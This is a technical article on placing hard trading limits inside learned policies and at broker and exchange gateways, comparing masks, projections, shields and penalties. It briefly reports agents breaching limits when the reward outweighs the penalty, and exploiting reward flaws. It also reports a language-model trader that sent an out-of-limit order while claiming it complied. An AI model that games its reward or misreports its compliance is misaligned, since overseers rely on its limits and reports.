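# Hard trading limits inside a learned policy and at broker and exchange gateways

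## Where an order can be stopped

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to choose, time and send orders in financial markets. Many of these programs follow rules written by a person. Others learn their rules by trying out orders, usually in a simulated market, while a learning procedure adjusts the program toward whatever earned the most. Either kind can send an unwanted order, and then another before anyone notices the first. Trading firms, brokers and exchanges therefore set limits on orders, such as a maximum size. A limit can be built into the program, restricting the orders it can choose, or enforced by a separate system that checks each order after the program sends it.

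### From the policy to the matching engine

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a program, called an agent, by trial and reward. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. In the customary notation, used in the open textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), s is the state, a the action, r the reward and π the policy, which is the trained rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Many policies are neural networks that give every action a probability, π(a|s). Training changes the network's parameters to increase the total reward. A frozen policy's parameters no longer change once it trades live.

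*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) describes an agent that has to sell a fixed number of lots (units of an asset) before a deadline in a simulated market. Its state combines public information (the best prices on offer, the volume waiting near them and the recent flow of orders) with private information (the time, the lots still to sell and the place of each of its own orders in the queue). Its action divides the remaining lots between a market order, which trades at once, limit orders, which wait at a stated price, and a fraction kept out of the market. The reward for a step is (c − n·p₀)/M, where c is the cash received, n is the number of lots sold, p₀ is the highest price any buyer was bidding at the start and M is the number of lots the agent began with.

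An action of this kind is a row of numbers, which other software has to turn into orders and send to an exchange. *Trading Infrastructure graphic*, an undated diagram from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, shows the route for firms that connect to an exchange directly. The firm's order management system picks the venue. A risk platform on the same server compares the order with preset limits and forwards it if it passes. The exchange's server then checks the order against another set of limits before it reaches the matching engine, which pairs buyers with sellers.

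The broker's role on this route varies. A broker may require customers to connect through its own server, or it may set limits on the exchange's server using tools that some exchanges provide. It may instead check remotely whether the customer has set any limits on the customer's own server, or rely on the exchange's checks. Only the first two arrangements let the broker enforce its own limits, which matters because the US Market Access Rule makes such checks the broker's legal duty in securities markets.

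A pre-trade control is an automatic check that an order must pass before it reaches the market. A risk gateway is the system at a broker or exchange that applies these controls to incoming orders, and a refused order is one that the gateway rejects.

Each check takes time, and the fastest traders have little to spare. On T7, Deutsche Börse's trading system, the shortest possible time between market data going out and an order coming back is 2,787 nanoseconds. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports that around ten participants take less than 2,830 nanoseconds in the most active products. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) draws on interviews with more than 30 people at trading firms, brokers, exchanges, clearinghouses and technology vendors. Most of the firms that built their own systems applied fewer pre-trade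 checks to some strategies than to others, and said they did so to save time.

### Four limits inside the agent

An action mask is code that gives forbidden actions zero probability before the policy chooses. Suppose that an agent can sell 0, 1,000, 5,000 or 50,000 shares, that its network gives these choices probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the firm allows no order above 20,000 (all of these numbers are invented). The mask sets the last probability to zero and divides the others by 0.9 so that they again add up to one. In general, with m(s,a) equal to 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, the agent draws its action from

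π′(a|s) = m(s,a)·π(a|s) / Σ_b m(s,b)·π(b|s).

Projection lets the policy choose freely, then replaces any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. Under a 20,000-share limit, an order for 50,000 shares becomes an order for 20,000. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write this as an optimization problem of finding the action closest to the original among those a safety function approves. They add that a sensible measure of distance may not exist when the actions are separate choices. Quantities have a natural distance between them, but it is hard to say whether "cancel" is closer to "buy" or to "sell".

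The third device, a shield, is a module that checks the agent's actions against a stated rule and removes or replaces those that break it. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, build shields in two forms. A pre-shield gives the agent a mask before it chooses, and a post-shield replaces a forbidden choice with a fallback, such as doing nothing. Both use a model of the environment to estimate how likely each action is to lead to an unsafe state even if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, and they permit the actions whose probability is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, their pre-shield permits the least dangerous one. A rule against losing more than a certain sum in a day would need such a model, because the loss depends on future prices, but a rule on order size only requires comparing two numbers.

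The last device is a penalty in the reward. Whenever the agent breaks the rule, a fixed amount λ is subtracted from the reward r used in training. The agent can still send the forbidden order, but training discourages it from doing so.

Designers can combine these devices. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) describes a simulated currency market in which the agent picks among ten actions under a mask. The simulator then recalculates which actions are legal and turns an illegal one into "hold", which is necessary only if the two calculations disagree. It also runs a separate check on margin (the collateral behind a leveraged position) and applies a penalty for any violation. The experiments vary the reward, the set of actions and the way positions grow, all on training data, so they don't measure what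 the mask itself contributes.

Some action spaces make a forbidden order impossible. Cheridito and Weiss's agent chooses fractions of its remaining lots. The fractions add up to one and the rounding never lets the total exceed the inventory, so the agent cannot oversell.

### A learned tendency and a hard limit

A penalty reduces the reward for breaching a limit, but a policy that maximizes reward will still breach it when the extra reward exceeds the penalty. If selling 50,000 shares instead of 20,000 would bring an extra reward of 0.3 on average and the penalty is 0.2 (invented numbers again), the policy sends the larger order. Raising the penalty to 0.5 reverses the choice in that state, though perhaps not in a rarer state where the extra reward is 0.6. *VAM* (2026), a study of chess, shows that as the penalty grows without bound, the optimal policy gives forbidden actions zero probability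 and the penalty becomes equivalent to a mask. Training with a finite penalty on a finite number of examples only approximates that optimal policy, and can leave some probability on the forbidden order.

Krasowski and colleagues list other ways the reward can fail as a safeguard. Its designer may have overlooked something that the agent then exploits. Even a correct reward does not determine how the policy will act in states unlike those in its training, and a market crash may well be such a state for a trading agent.

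Pranger and Könighofer's experiments show that agents can keep breaching a limit even when they are penalized for it. In a grid game with slippery tiles, the agent gained 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for sliding into lava. Agents without a shield came to earn a reasonable reward, averaged over five runs, but kept sliding into lava throughout training. In a second game, where an opponent patrolled the grid, the unshielded agents never learned to avoid it. Shielded agents did far better in both games. These results apply only partly to trading, because the games are toy environments and an agent in training still experiments, which a frozen policy may do much less. They are still evidence against assuming that an agent that performs its task well has also learned to respect the rules.

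A penalty therefore trains the policy to tend to avoid breaches. They may become very rare, but they remain possible. A mask, a projection or a shield with a definite rule is a hard limit, because code around the network prevents the forbidden order whatever the network computes.

A hard limit holds only while its inputs are correct. Krasowski and colleagues' guarantee depends on a model that covers every safety-relevant feature of the real system. Pranger and Könighofer's shield also needs a user-written function that translates the agent's observations into the model's terms, and a mistake in that function would make the shield evaluate the wrong situation. Cheridito and Weiss's agent cannot sell more than its recorded inventory, so it can sell more than it actually holds if the record is too high.

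A penalty also differs from a mask or shield in who can change it. Developers choose the size of a penalty before training. Afterwards, its effect is spread across the network's parameters, so no one can read or adjust it directly. Changing it requires retraining, and later training for another purpose could weaken it. A mask or shield is ordinary code, which training cannot weaken, but anyone at the firm with access to the code can quickly loosen it. The Chicago Fed's interviews suggest this is a practical worry, since a few firms said they altered old trading code and had it running live within minutes. In a well-run firm, traders may set limits only below the risk manager's.

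A broker's or an exchange's limit lies beyond the agent's developers altogether, unless the broker or exchange gives them the means to change it.

### One order, three limits

*Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), published by the Futures Industry Association (FIA), a trade body, recommends that traders, brokers and exchanges each set the same kind of limit, and gives maximum order size as an example. The trader sets a maximum to avoid sending orders that exceed its own risk tolerance. The broker sets another, based on its review of what that customer should be able to send. The exchange sets a third for each product, to block orders large enough to disrupt price formation. FIA intends these practices to apply to any technology, and it mentions artificial intelligence by name. The practices are an industry's advice to its own members, and the paper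 does not test how well the limits work.

Suppose a trading firm's risk platform rejects orders above 20,000 shares, its broker rejects those above 100,000, and the exchange rejects those above 250,000. An agent holds 30,000 shares, but a faulty data feed reports 300,000, so the policy tries to sell 300,000 at once. A mask that forbids selling more than the agent holds reads the same feed and lets the order through. The risk platform checks only the order's size, so it rejects the order. If someone had mistakenly set the platform's limit to 2,000,000, the order would reach the broker and be rejected there. If the broker had no limit either, the exchange would reject it.

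If the faulty feed gives 90,000 while the firm's setting is still wrong, the order passes both the broker and the exchange, and the firm sells 60,000 more shares than it had. Both outside checks are working correctly. The broker had judged that this customer could safely send 90,000 shares, and the exchange had judged that its market could absorb them.

A limit on each order also does not restrain a series of orders. Fifteen sales of 20,000 shares add up to the same 300,000, and each satisfies all three limits. FIA therefore recommends a maximum intraday position, which counts orders still waiting in the market as well as completed trades. It also recommends a cap on how many times a strategy may repeat an execution before a person has to switch it back on. FIA believes the trader should set that cap because the right number depends on the strategy.

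FIA also recommends that the system block orders in any instrument for which nobody has entered a size limit. It wants exchanges to publish their limits so that participants can design their systems around them. The builder of an agent could then copy the exchange's limit into the mask. If a broker uses a kill switch, a control that halts all of a participant's trading at once, FIA says the trader should not be able to undo it.

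### What each layer can see

The policy can use only its own inputs. These may include the agent's task and inventory, which the gateways do not receive, so a sale of 5,000 shares looks normal to a broker even if the agent was supposed to buy. If the developers left out the firm's other positions, or if a feed is stale, the policy cannot account for the missing information.

A broker can see all the orders a customer sends through it, in every market it serves, but not those sent through other brokers. If a customer uses several brokers, none of them can see the customer's total exposure when an order arrives. This is why FIA wants brokers to calculate credit limits, which cap that exposure, after trades rather than before them.

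An exchange sees every participant's orders, but only in its own market. It is well placed to apply market-wide controls, such as refusing orders priced too far from recent trades, but much less able to notice a firm building up a dangerous position across several venues. Even within its own market, one exchange told the Chicago Fed researchers in 2012, it could detect a runaway algorithm that moved the price sharply, but not one that added to its position little by little. The tools have changed since then, but FIA's reasoning about credit limits shows that visibility was still divided in 2024.

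The Chicago Fed study also found that some brokers made no checks of their own and relied on the exchange to catch mistakes, although an exchange's controls might not stop every erroneous order. It concluded that each firm on the order's route should have its own controls and not depend solely on another's. Engineers call this defense in depth, where one check can stop what another misses. It assumes that a single fault won't make all the checks fail together, which is known as a common-cause failure.

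## Masking forbidden orders compared with refusing them

A mask and a gateway can both keep an agent's position within a cap, but if a gateway refuses a forbidden order, the agent may keep sending it.

### One cap, enforced in two places

Suppose an agent can buy 100 shares, hold, or sell 100 shares, and its neural network gives these actions scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 11.107. The agent therefore buys with probability 0.665, holds with probability 0.245 and sells with probability 0.090.

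When the position reaches its cap, the mask replaces the score for "buy" with minus infinity, or with a negative number so large that its exponential rounds to zero. The sum of the exponentials falls to 3.718, and the probabilities become 0 for buying, 0.731 for holding and 0.269 for selling.

Without the mask, the network still tries to buy with probability p = 0.665, and a gateway refuses each purchase above the cap. If the draws are independent and the agent's observations don't change in the meantime, the chance of exactly k refusals before the agent picks something else is pᵏ(1 − p). The average number of refusals is p/(1 − p), here 0.665/0.335, or about two. At p = 0.99 it would be 99. The agent then holds with probability 0.731 or sells with probability 0.269, just as under the mask, so in this idealized case the gateway only adds refused orders and delay. Since holding sends no order,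 staff watching the gateway would count more refusals between accepted orders, on average 0.665/0.090, or about 7.4 for each sale.

Some agents always take the top-scoring action instead of sampling at random. Saidd evaluates the simulated currency trader this way, for example. A refused purchase leaves the position unchanged, and a frozen policy learns nothing from the refusal. The agent therefore sends the same order again until some other input changes enough to put a different action on top. At ten decisions a second, that makes 36,000 refused orders an hour. Prices usually change within an hour, but a rising price could still keep "buy" on top.

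If buying is forbidden and the scores are 2 for buying, 1 for holding and 0 for selling, a masked agent that takes the top allowed action would hold. It would make the same trades as the agent behind the gateway, but without sending the 36,000 messages. If selling scored 1 and holding 0, the trades would differ too, because the masked agent would sell while the agent behind the gateway would keep trying to buy and never sell.

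### Why training may not stop the repeats

Some simulators ignore an action that the rules forbid, some penalize it and some block the move, as Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. If the simulator ignores a refused purchase, the agent's cash and shares stay the same, time advances one step, and the agent earns what it would have earned by holding, so the reward does not discourage the attempt. The network may well keep preferring to buy, because buying was a good choice in the very similar states just below the cap.

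Zabounidis and colleagues prove that training lowers the probability of a forbidden action under certain conditions, including that the action is strictly worse than the best permitted one. At the cap, a refused purchase has the same effect as holding, so this condition fails when holding is the best permitted action. The condition is met when selling would earn more, because an agent that tries to buy misses a better sale and can learn from the difference in reward.

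An older set of experiments, in Huang and Ontañón's *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020), includes agents that received no penalty for invalid actions. The agents played μRTS, a small strategy game on a square grid, for at most 200 steps per game. An agent earned one point when a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base. To act, the agent first had to choose the square of the unit to command. Usually only two units could take orders, so a random choice was valid 2 times in 16 on the smallest map and 2 times in 576 on the largest. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over four runs.

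On the smallest map, the unpenalized agent learned the task fairly well and made only about five invalid picks a game. It lost harvesting time with each wasted step, which was evidently enough to teach it to avoid them. On the three larger maps it hardly ever scored, and on the largest it picked an invalid unit about 198 times in a game of at most 200 steps. The agent had failed to find the reward, and without a better use for its steps, it did not learn to avoid invalid actions. A trading agent may be less prone to this failure because it usually gains or loses something at every step.

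### Penalties and masks in training

The obvious fix is to penalize forbidden orders. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) describes penalties as a common approach. If a refused order and holding would otherwise earn the same reward, even a small penalty makes holding the better choice.

Huang and Ontañón compared a mask with penalties of three sizes. Their mask covered the choice of unit and attack target but left out other rules for simplicity, so a masked agent could still make invalid choices, such as an invalid direction. The table gives the average reward per game over the last ten games. An agent that scored 40 had solved the task.

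| How the agent was handled | 4×4 map | 10×10 map | 16×16 map | 24×24 map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| No penalty | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Mask in training, none afterwards | 33.53 | 25.93 | 17.32 | 17.37 |

The masked agents solved every map, after 9% to 18% of their training. With one exception, the penalized agents made almost no invalid actions by the end of training, but they also harvested almost nothing outside the smallest map. The heaviest penalty failed even on that map, apparently because it discouraged the agent from exploring. A trading agent could likewise avoid rejections at the gateway by not trading.

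Zabounidis and colleagues propose a reason why training without a mask goes so badly. A network uses the same parameters in every state, so when training lowers an action's probability in states where it is invalid, it also lowers it in states where the action is valid but which the agent has not yet reached. For a simplified policy, they show that the action's probability when it first becomes valid is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K is the sum of the downward pushes so far. With ten actions and K = 5, this limit is about 0.0007. In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, the probability of descending a staircase while standing on one began at about 0.023 and fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. An order to close a position could be suppressed in the same way, since it is invalid whenever the agent holds nothing, including at the start.

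These agents did recover with enough training. With the strongest of the three network designs, agents trained without a mask ended with an average return of 43.9 in Craftax, compared with 45.6 for masked agents. In a simpler version of the game, the unmasked agents scored slightly higher, at 19.2 compared with 18.9. So Huang and Ontañón's huge gaps probably came partly from their short training runs. Stappert and colleagues did find a task where the mask seemed indispensable. Their agent had to manage an electrical load with a limited number of switch-offs, and it never learned to do so without a mask. A daily quota of orders would pose a similar problem.

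The mask also has to enter the calculation that updates the network. Suppose the three-action agent holds at the cap and earns a good reward. The update then moves the scores for buying, holding and selling in the proportions 0, 0.269 and −0.269 if it uses the masked probabilities, but −0.665, 0.755 and −0.090 if it ignores the mask. Huang and Ontañón tested agents that chose under the mask but learned without it. These agents did well in the end, and on the smallest map they found extra resources to harvest. But their policies changed much more abruptly from one update to the next, and on the largest map they needed 49% of the training to solve the task, against 18% for agents that used the mask for both choosing and learning. A side effect of using it for both is that the score for "buy" at the cap gets no correction, which matters if the mask ever goes missing.

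### A mask for currency trading

Saidd's agent picks among ten orders, and a mask blocks any whose conditions are not met. The agent can open a long position, which gains when the price rises, or a short one, which gains when it falls, only if it holds nothing and has enough free margin. It can add to a position only if it already has one in that direction, has enough free margin and has not reached a cap on the number of additions. Adding after a gain and adding after a loss are separate orders with separate caps. Reducing or closing requires an open position, and reversing from long to short or from short to long also requires margin for the new side. Holding is always allowed. The agent also receives the mask as an input.

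The agent learns by estimating values. For each action, its network predicts Q, the total future reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. After each step, training moves the prediction toward a target,

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum covers only the actions a′ that are legal there. Saidd masks both the choice of action and this target, so that the agent learns under the same rules it acts under.

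To see why the second mask is needed, suppose the 2, 1 and 0 of the earlier example are action values in a next state where the position is at its cap, so that buying, valued at 2, is forbidden. With r = 0 and Saidd's γ of 0.99, the masked target is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Without the mask it would be 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, which includes the value of a purchase the agent can't make. Because the agent never makes that purchase, its experience would never correct the 2. The error would also pass back to earlier states and make running the position up to the cap look attractive.

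Saidd's simulator turns an illegal order into a hold and applies a penalty, which distinguishes it from a hold the policy chose. Several different illegal orders still lead to the same result (action aliasing), as they can under projection.

Saidd trained the main agents for a million steps on 20,000 hourly prices of the euro against the dollar. The ten-order agent returned 57.09% with a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of 0.765. A simpler agent that could only hold or aim for a long or short position returned 33.21% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.433 and about half the turnover. These figures come from one random seed and, like all of Saidd's results, from training data, so they are weak evidence of future profits.

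### How often trading agents are refused

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates for language models acting as traders. Each model started with $100,000 in a simulated market and made three decisions a day for ten days. A program checked every order against the market's rules and the state of the account. If it refused an order, the account stayed unchanged and simulated time still advanced. The average share of orders refused was 8.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable and 18.9% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

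The experimental set-up raised these refusal rates. Luo and colleagues added a 15% price jump and a 15% fall to test the price-limit rules, and in some prompts they promised the model a bonus for profit and told it to "push every boundary". Models had more refusals when told to be aggressive than when told to be conservative. Astra's rates were 14.6% and 3.2%, respectively. Sessions with no orders lowered the rates because they counted as zero refusals. After weighting, these sessions made up 42.5% of Astra's total and 10.7% of Claude Fable's. Kimi's rate is the least certain because Kimi completed only 77% of its sessions.

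Knowing a rule did not guarantee an acceptable order. In an earlier run, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro held 900 shares in a market where prices could move no more than 10% a day. It wrote that the price had risen 15.4%, past the limit, then tried to sell all 900 shares at that price while stating that the order complied with the rules. The program refused the sale because the price was outside the limit and because the model had bought 100 of the shares that day and could not yet resell them. The prompt had left out the purchase dates, so the model could not directly check the second rule.

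*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) counted refused orders by cause. Its agents, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, made a decision every minute in 12-minute simulated sessions and were told the reason for any refusal. The stricter of two gateways refused 89 of Sonnet's orders when its task was to offer both to buy and to sell. Of these, 63 broke a limit on how many price levels it could quote at once, 16 broke a ban on trading with itself, and only 9 exceeded the cap on its total waiting orders. The gateway reduced Sonnet's completed two-way trading by about 15%. The count covers only refusals, so it doesn't give a refusal rate per order sent, and it doesn't separate first attempts from repeats.

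Researchers could report such figures more often. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for language models that trade stocks, refuses and logs orders that exceed position limits, but none of its ten headline measures is a refusal rate. There seems to be no published refusal rate for a trader trained by reinforcement learning, or for any learned agent trading real money. The 36,000 an hour is therefore what a frozen policy could do under the stated assumptions, and no one seems to have measured how often real policies come close.

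### Showing the agent its limit, or making it pause

A penalty for refused orders can teach an agent to hold only at the cap if the agent can tell when it is there, which it can do by observing how much it may still buy. Suppose that an agent cannot observe its position, is at the cap 30% of the time, earns 0.1 by buying below the cap and loses 0.2 for each refusal (invented numbers again). Buying then earns 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.01 on average, more than the zero from holding, so the agent learns to always buy. If it can observe the remaining limit, it can learn to buy below the cap and hold at it.

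Luo and colleagues also tried a fuller prompt that gave their models exact prices, same-day purchases and the numerical limits. Refusal rates were 7.8% for Astra and 12.3% for Claude Fable, close to the 8.9% and 11.5% under the standard prompt. Too few pairs of sessions finished to show reliably whether the extra information helped. They did not test the effect of remembering a refusal, since each prompt left out the earlier messages.

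An input recording whether the last order was refused may stop a policy that always takes its top action from repeating a refused order. The first refusal changes the input from 0 to 1, which may be enough to make "hold" the top action. If it isn't, the input stays at 1 and the agent sends the same order again. If a hold resets the input to 0, the agent may alternate between buying and holding, which still produces 18,000 refused orders an hour. The developers also have to include the input during training, because a frozen network won't have learned to use an input it never received.

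A program outside the policy can impose a pause without any change to the policy, for example by blocking all orders for 60 seconds after five refusals in a row. An agent making ten decisions a second would reach the fifth refusal in about half a second, so the 36,000 refused orders an hour would fall to about 300. This reduces the load on the gateway, but it also stops the agent from selling during the pause, which could be costly in a falling market. It would be better to block only the order that keeps failing and let the agent choose among the rest. The block would then act as a temporary mask based on the gateway's refusals.

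The threshold for the pause also needs care. The agent that draws its actions at random, with a 0.665 chance of buying, will send five refused purchases in a row 13% of the time when it reaches the cap, although it would soon have moved on without a pause. The pause must also be based on a count of refused orders. Nandi and colleagues' gateways can block an account that cancels more than 90% of its recent orders, but refused orders are left out of that count, so an agent that only repeated a refused purchase would never trigger the block. The limit on repeated executions that FIA recommends could miss the same agent because none of its orders execute.

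Of these remedies, only a mask prevents the first refused order as well as later ones, and it does so only while it is running with the right data and rules.

### How a mask fails

A mask applies its rule to a record of the position, which can be out of date. Suppose an agent holds 900 shares under a cap of 1,000, its top action is to buy 100, and each completed trade takes half a second to reach the record. At ten decisions a second, the agent sends five purchases before the record shows the first. All five pass the mask, and the position ends at 1,400. Counting each order against the cap as soon as the agent sends it would prevent this. A gateway would also refuse the extra purchases if it kept its own count of orders, but not if it read the same slow record.

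Sometimes the record is an estimate. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) train a network to work out which facts are true from raw data, such as an image of a puzzle. Their mask treats the most likely set of facts as true and forbids any action that conflicts with them. In four test environments, this greatly reduced rule-breaking during training but did not end it. A trading firm that knows its exact position has no reason to accept any violations of a position cap, but it might have to accept some violations of a rule that depends on something it can only estimate, such as how much the market can absorb.

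The mask may also lack a rule that the gateway enforces. Nandi and colleagues counted 89 refusals, of which 9 came from the cap on total waiting orders, so a mask that copied only that cap would have prevented about a tenth of them. Their gateways also limit order size according to the number of shares currently on offer at the best prices, so a mask with a fixed size limit would stop matching the gateway's limit as the market changed.

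Some rules can stop applying when a developer combines several masks. Stappert and colleagues describe one method in which an action must pass both masks, and another in which the second mask applies only when the first forbids nothing. They propose the second method for ranking rules of thumb, but it would be dangerous for hard limits. If the first mask enforced a position cap and the second banned the resale of shares bought that day, the resale ban would stop applying whenever the position reached the cap.

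Requiring an action to pass every mask can leave no legal action. Huang and Ontañón's software replaces a forbidden action's score with a number such as −100,000,000. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so if all three of the earlier agent's actions received that score, each would have a probability of one third, and the agent could again choose the forbidden purchase. If the software used minus infinity instead, it would try to divide zero by zero. Keeping one action always legal, as Saidd does with "hold", avoids both problems.

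An overly strict mask is harder to notice. Stappert and colleagues found that masks built on poor rules of thumb could lower an agent's performance by keeping it from better actions. A trading mask that stopped purchases at half the real cap would cause no refused orders, so the mistake would not show up in the gateway's log. Developers could find it by logging which action the network would have chosen without the mask.

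Finally, the mask may be missing when the agent goes live. SB3-Contrib, an open-source reinforcement-learning library, includes a widely used implementation of masking that can fetch the mask automatically during training. After training, the mask applies only if the user's code passes it with each request for an action, which the documentation describes as optional. A developer who trains an agent correctly can therefore deploy it without its mask by leaving out one argument.

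The last row of Huang and Ontañón's table gives the results after they removed the mask. The agents still harvested some resources, and on the larger maps they harvested far more than the penalized agents did, which Huang and Ontañón count in masking's favor. But on the largest map, these agents also picked an invalid unit about 150 times a game. A gateway checking their actions would have refused most of them.

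Zabounidis and colleagues ran the same test in Craftax. Agents trained with a mask fell from returns of between 30 and 46 to −0.9 without it, whichever network design they used. Because the mask had always excluded invalid actions, the networks had never needed to learn which actions were valid, and their internal representations of states with and without a staircase were very similar. Huang and Ontañón's agents may have lost less performance because their incomplete mask had left them some invalid actions to learn from, or because harvesting was an easier task.

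As a remedy, Zabounidis and colleagues train the network, while the mask is still in place, to predict which actions are valid. Agents with the best version of this training scored 48.8 in Craftax with the true mask and 43.2 with their own predictions instead. The predictions were about 99% accurate, which is good enough for a game but not for the only check on a position cap. If that check were wrong once in a hundred times, an agent making ten decisions a second would exceed the cap within minutes.

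## Building a correction into the policy or into its environment

A mask suits an agent that picks from a short list of orders. An agent that chooses a quantity has thousands of possible orders, so its developers may prefer to let it propose any quantity and then correct orders that break a limit. The correction is usually a projection, which replaces the proposed order with the nearest permitted one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) ask whether the projection should count as part of the policy or as part of the environment in which the policy learns. The choice doesn't affect how orders are corrected, but it can change what the policy learns.

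### The nearest permitted order

Let a be the action that the policy proposes in state s, and let A(s) be the set of actions that the limits permit in that state. The projection is

Φ(s,a) = argmin over b in A(s) of ½‖b − a‖²,

that is, the permitted action b at the smallest straight-line distance from a. A permitted action is already at distance zero from itself, so it passes through unchanged. If an agent holds 900 shares under a cap of 1,000, it can buy at most 100 more, and for purchases the formula reduces to the smaller of a and 100.

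Markgraf and colleagues assume that A(s) is convex, which means every point on a straight line between two permitted actions is also permitted. Convexity guarantees a single nearest permitted action. Some trading rules break the assumption. If an exchange accepts no order smaller than 100 shares, an order for 50 is as close to 0 as to 100, and the developer needs another rule to choose between them.

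The nearest permitted order also may not be the best one. Suppose an agent wants to buy 100 shares on each of two exchanges but may buy only 100 in total. The nearest permitted order is 50 on each. Suppose also that the cost of a shortfall grows with its square and is four times as high on the first exchange. The even split then costs 4 × 50² + 50² = 12,500, while buying 80 shares on the first exchange and 20 on the second costs 4 × 20² + 80² = 8,000. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (Lin and Xu, 2026) weights the distance in a similar way, using the curvature of the predicted value. In its simulations of a four-rotor drone, the weighted correction kept the drone safe and lost less value than the unweighted one.

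### Two places for the same code

In the first design, the correction is part of the environment. For example, the policy proposes buying 400 shares, the simulator buys 100, and the learning algorithm records a choice of 400 and the reward that followed. The algorithm needs no changes.

In the second design, the correction is the last layer of the policy, so the policy's output is already 100. To adjust the network, training works backward through this layer, calculating how much the corrected order would change if the proposed order changed slightly.

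Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same optimal value, meaning the highest expected total reward that any policy can earn from a given state. In both, a state leads to a proposed order, then to a corrected order, then to a reward and a new state. The designs differ only in which of these steps count as part of the policy. A policy in the first design can directly propose any permitted orders that a policy in the second sends, and they will pass through unchanged.

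However, training rarely finds the best policy when actions are continuous, so the two designs can still produce different results. The theorem also does not determine what an optimal policy proposes. If buying 100 shares is the best permitted choice, a policy that proposes 5,000 in the first design earns as much as one that proposes 100, unless someone removes the correction.

Developers also have to decide whether to store the proposed or the executed order in the training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the executed order for the critic, the network that predicts future reward, because otherwise the critic learns to attribute results to orders that never took place. Contrary to this advice, the critic in the first design evaluates the proposed order. For the policy's own updates, algorithms that learn only from their current policy's choices have to store the proposed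 action, according to *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024).

### Orders that training cannot tell apart

If an agent holds 900 shares and its position is capped at 1,000, the correction reduces buy orders for 150, 400 and 5,000 shares to 100. All three orders leave the agent with the same position, cash and reward. This is called action aliasing, and it means that the reward can't train the agent to prefer the order for 150 to the order for 5,000.

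When an action contains several quantities, aliasing hides only some changes to the proposal. Under a combined limit of 100 shares on two exchanges, proposals of (150, 50) and (180, 80) both become (100, 0), because the projection subtracts the same amount from each quantity. A proposal of (130, 50) becomes (90, 10). The correction preserves the difference between the two quantities and discards the excess in their total. In general, it discards the part of the proposal that extends past the limit at right angles to its boundary. *SAFTER* (2026), which trains policies behind a similar filter, reports that the signal that updates the policy loses the corresponding part.

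Aliasing does no immediate harm if the agent would ideally buy 250 shares, because every proposal above the 100-share limit then produces the best permitted purchase. It can do harm if the ideal purchase is below the limit. Suppose that buying x hundred shares has a value of −(x − 0.6)², which is highest at 60 shares. A policy that proposes 400 shares buys 100, for a value of −0.16. A slightly smaller proposal would give the same value, so the policy gets no indication that buying 60 would be better.

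The two designs lose this information at different points. Both train a policy together with a critic. If the policy is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same action in the same state, the update is

∇J = E[∇π(s) · ∇Q(s,a)].

Here J is the total reward that training is meant to increase, and E is an average over the states the policy visits. The first factor measures how the action changes with the network's parameters, and the second measures how the critic's prediction Q changes with the action. Training moves the order in whichever direction raises Q.

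When the environment applies the correction, an accurate critic assigns −0.16 to every purchase above 100 shares. The critic's slope at x = 4 is zero, so the policy isn't updated and keeps proposing 400 shares. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

When the correction is in the policy, the critic evaluates only corrected orders and has no flat stretch. At the corrected purchase, x = 1, its slope is −2 × (1 − 0.6) = −0.8, which correctly indicates that buying less is better. Training multiplies this slope by the correction's slope, which is 1 below the cap, where each extra share proposed is an extra share bought, and 0 above it. Above the cap, the gradient is therefore −0.8 × 0 = 0. If several limits apply at once, the gradient can vanish in several directions.

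In practice, a flat critic does less damage than the zero in the second design, which comes from an exact calculation and is present at every update. The critic is fully flat only if its network has learned the true values, and an imperfect network may have a slope that happens to point the right way. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to hurt the second design more. They also illustrated both failures for one fixed state of a simulated drone, where the best action was well within the limits. Neither design had reached that action after 50 updates.

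The position of the correction makes no difference for an algorithm such as A2C (advantage actor-critic), whose policy draws its actions at random. A2C makes a proposed action more probable if the result was better than the critic predicted from the state alone. The proposed actions, states and rewards are the same in both designs, and Markgraf and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, every update is then identical. A2C still can't distinguish 150 from 5,000, but one of its random draws may be a purchase of 60 shares, which will earn a higher reward.

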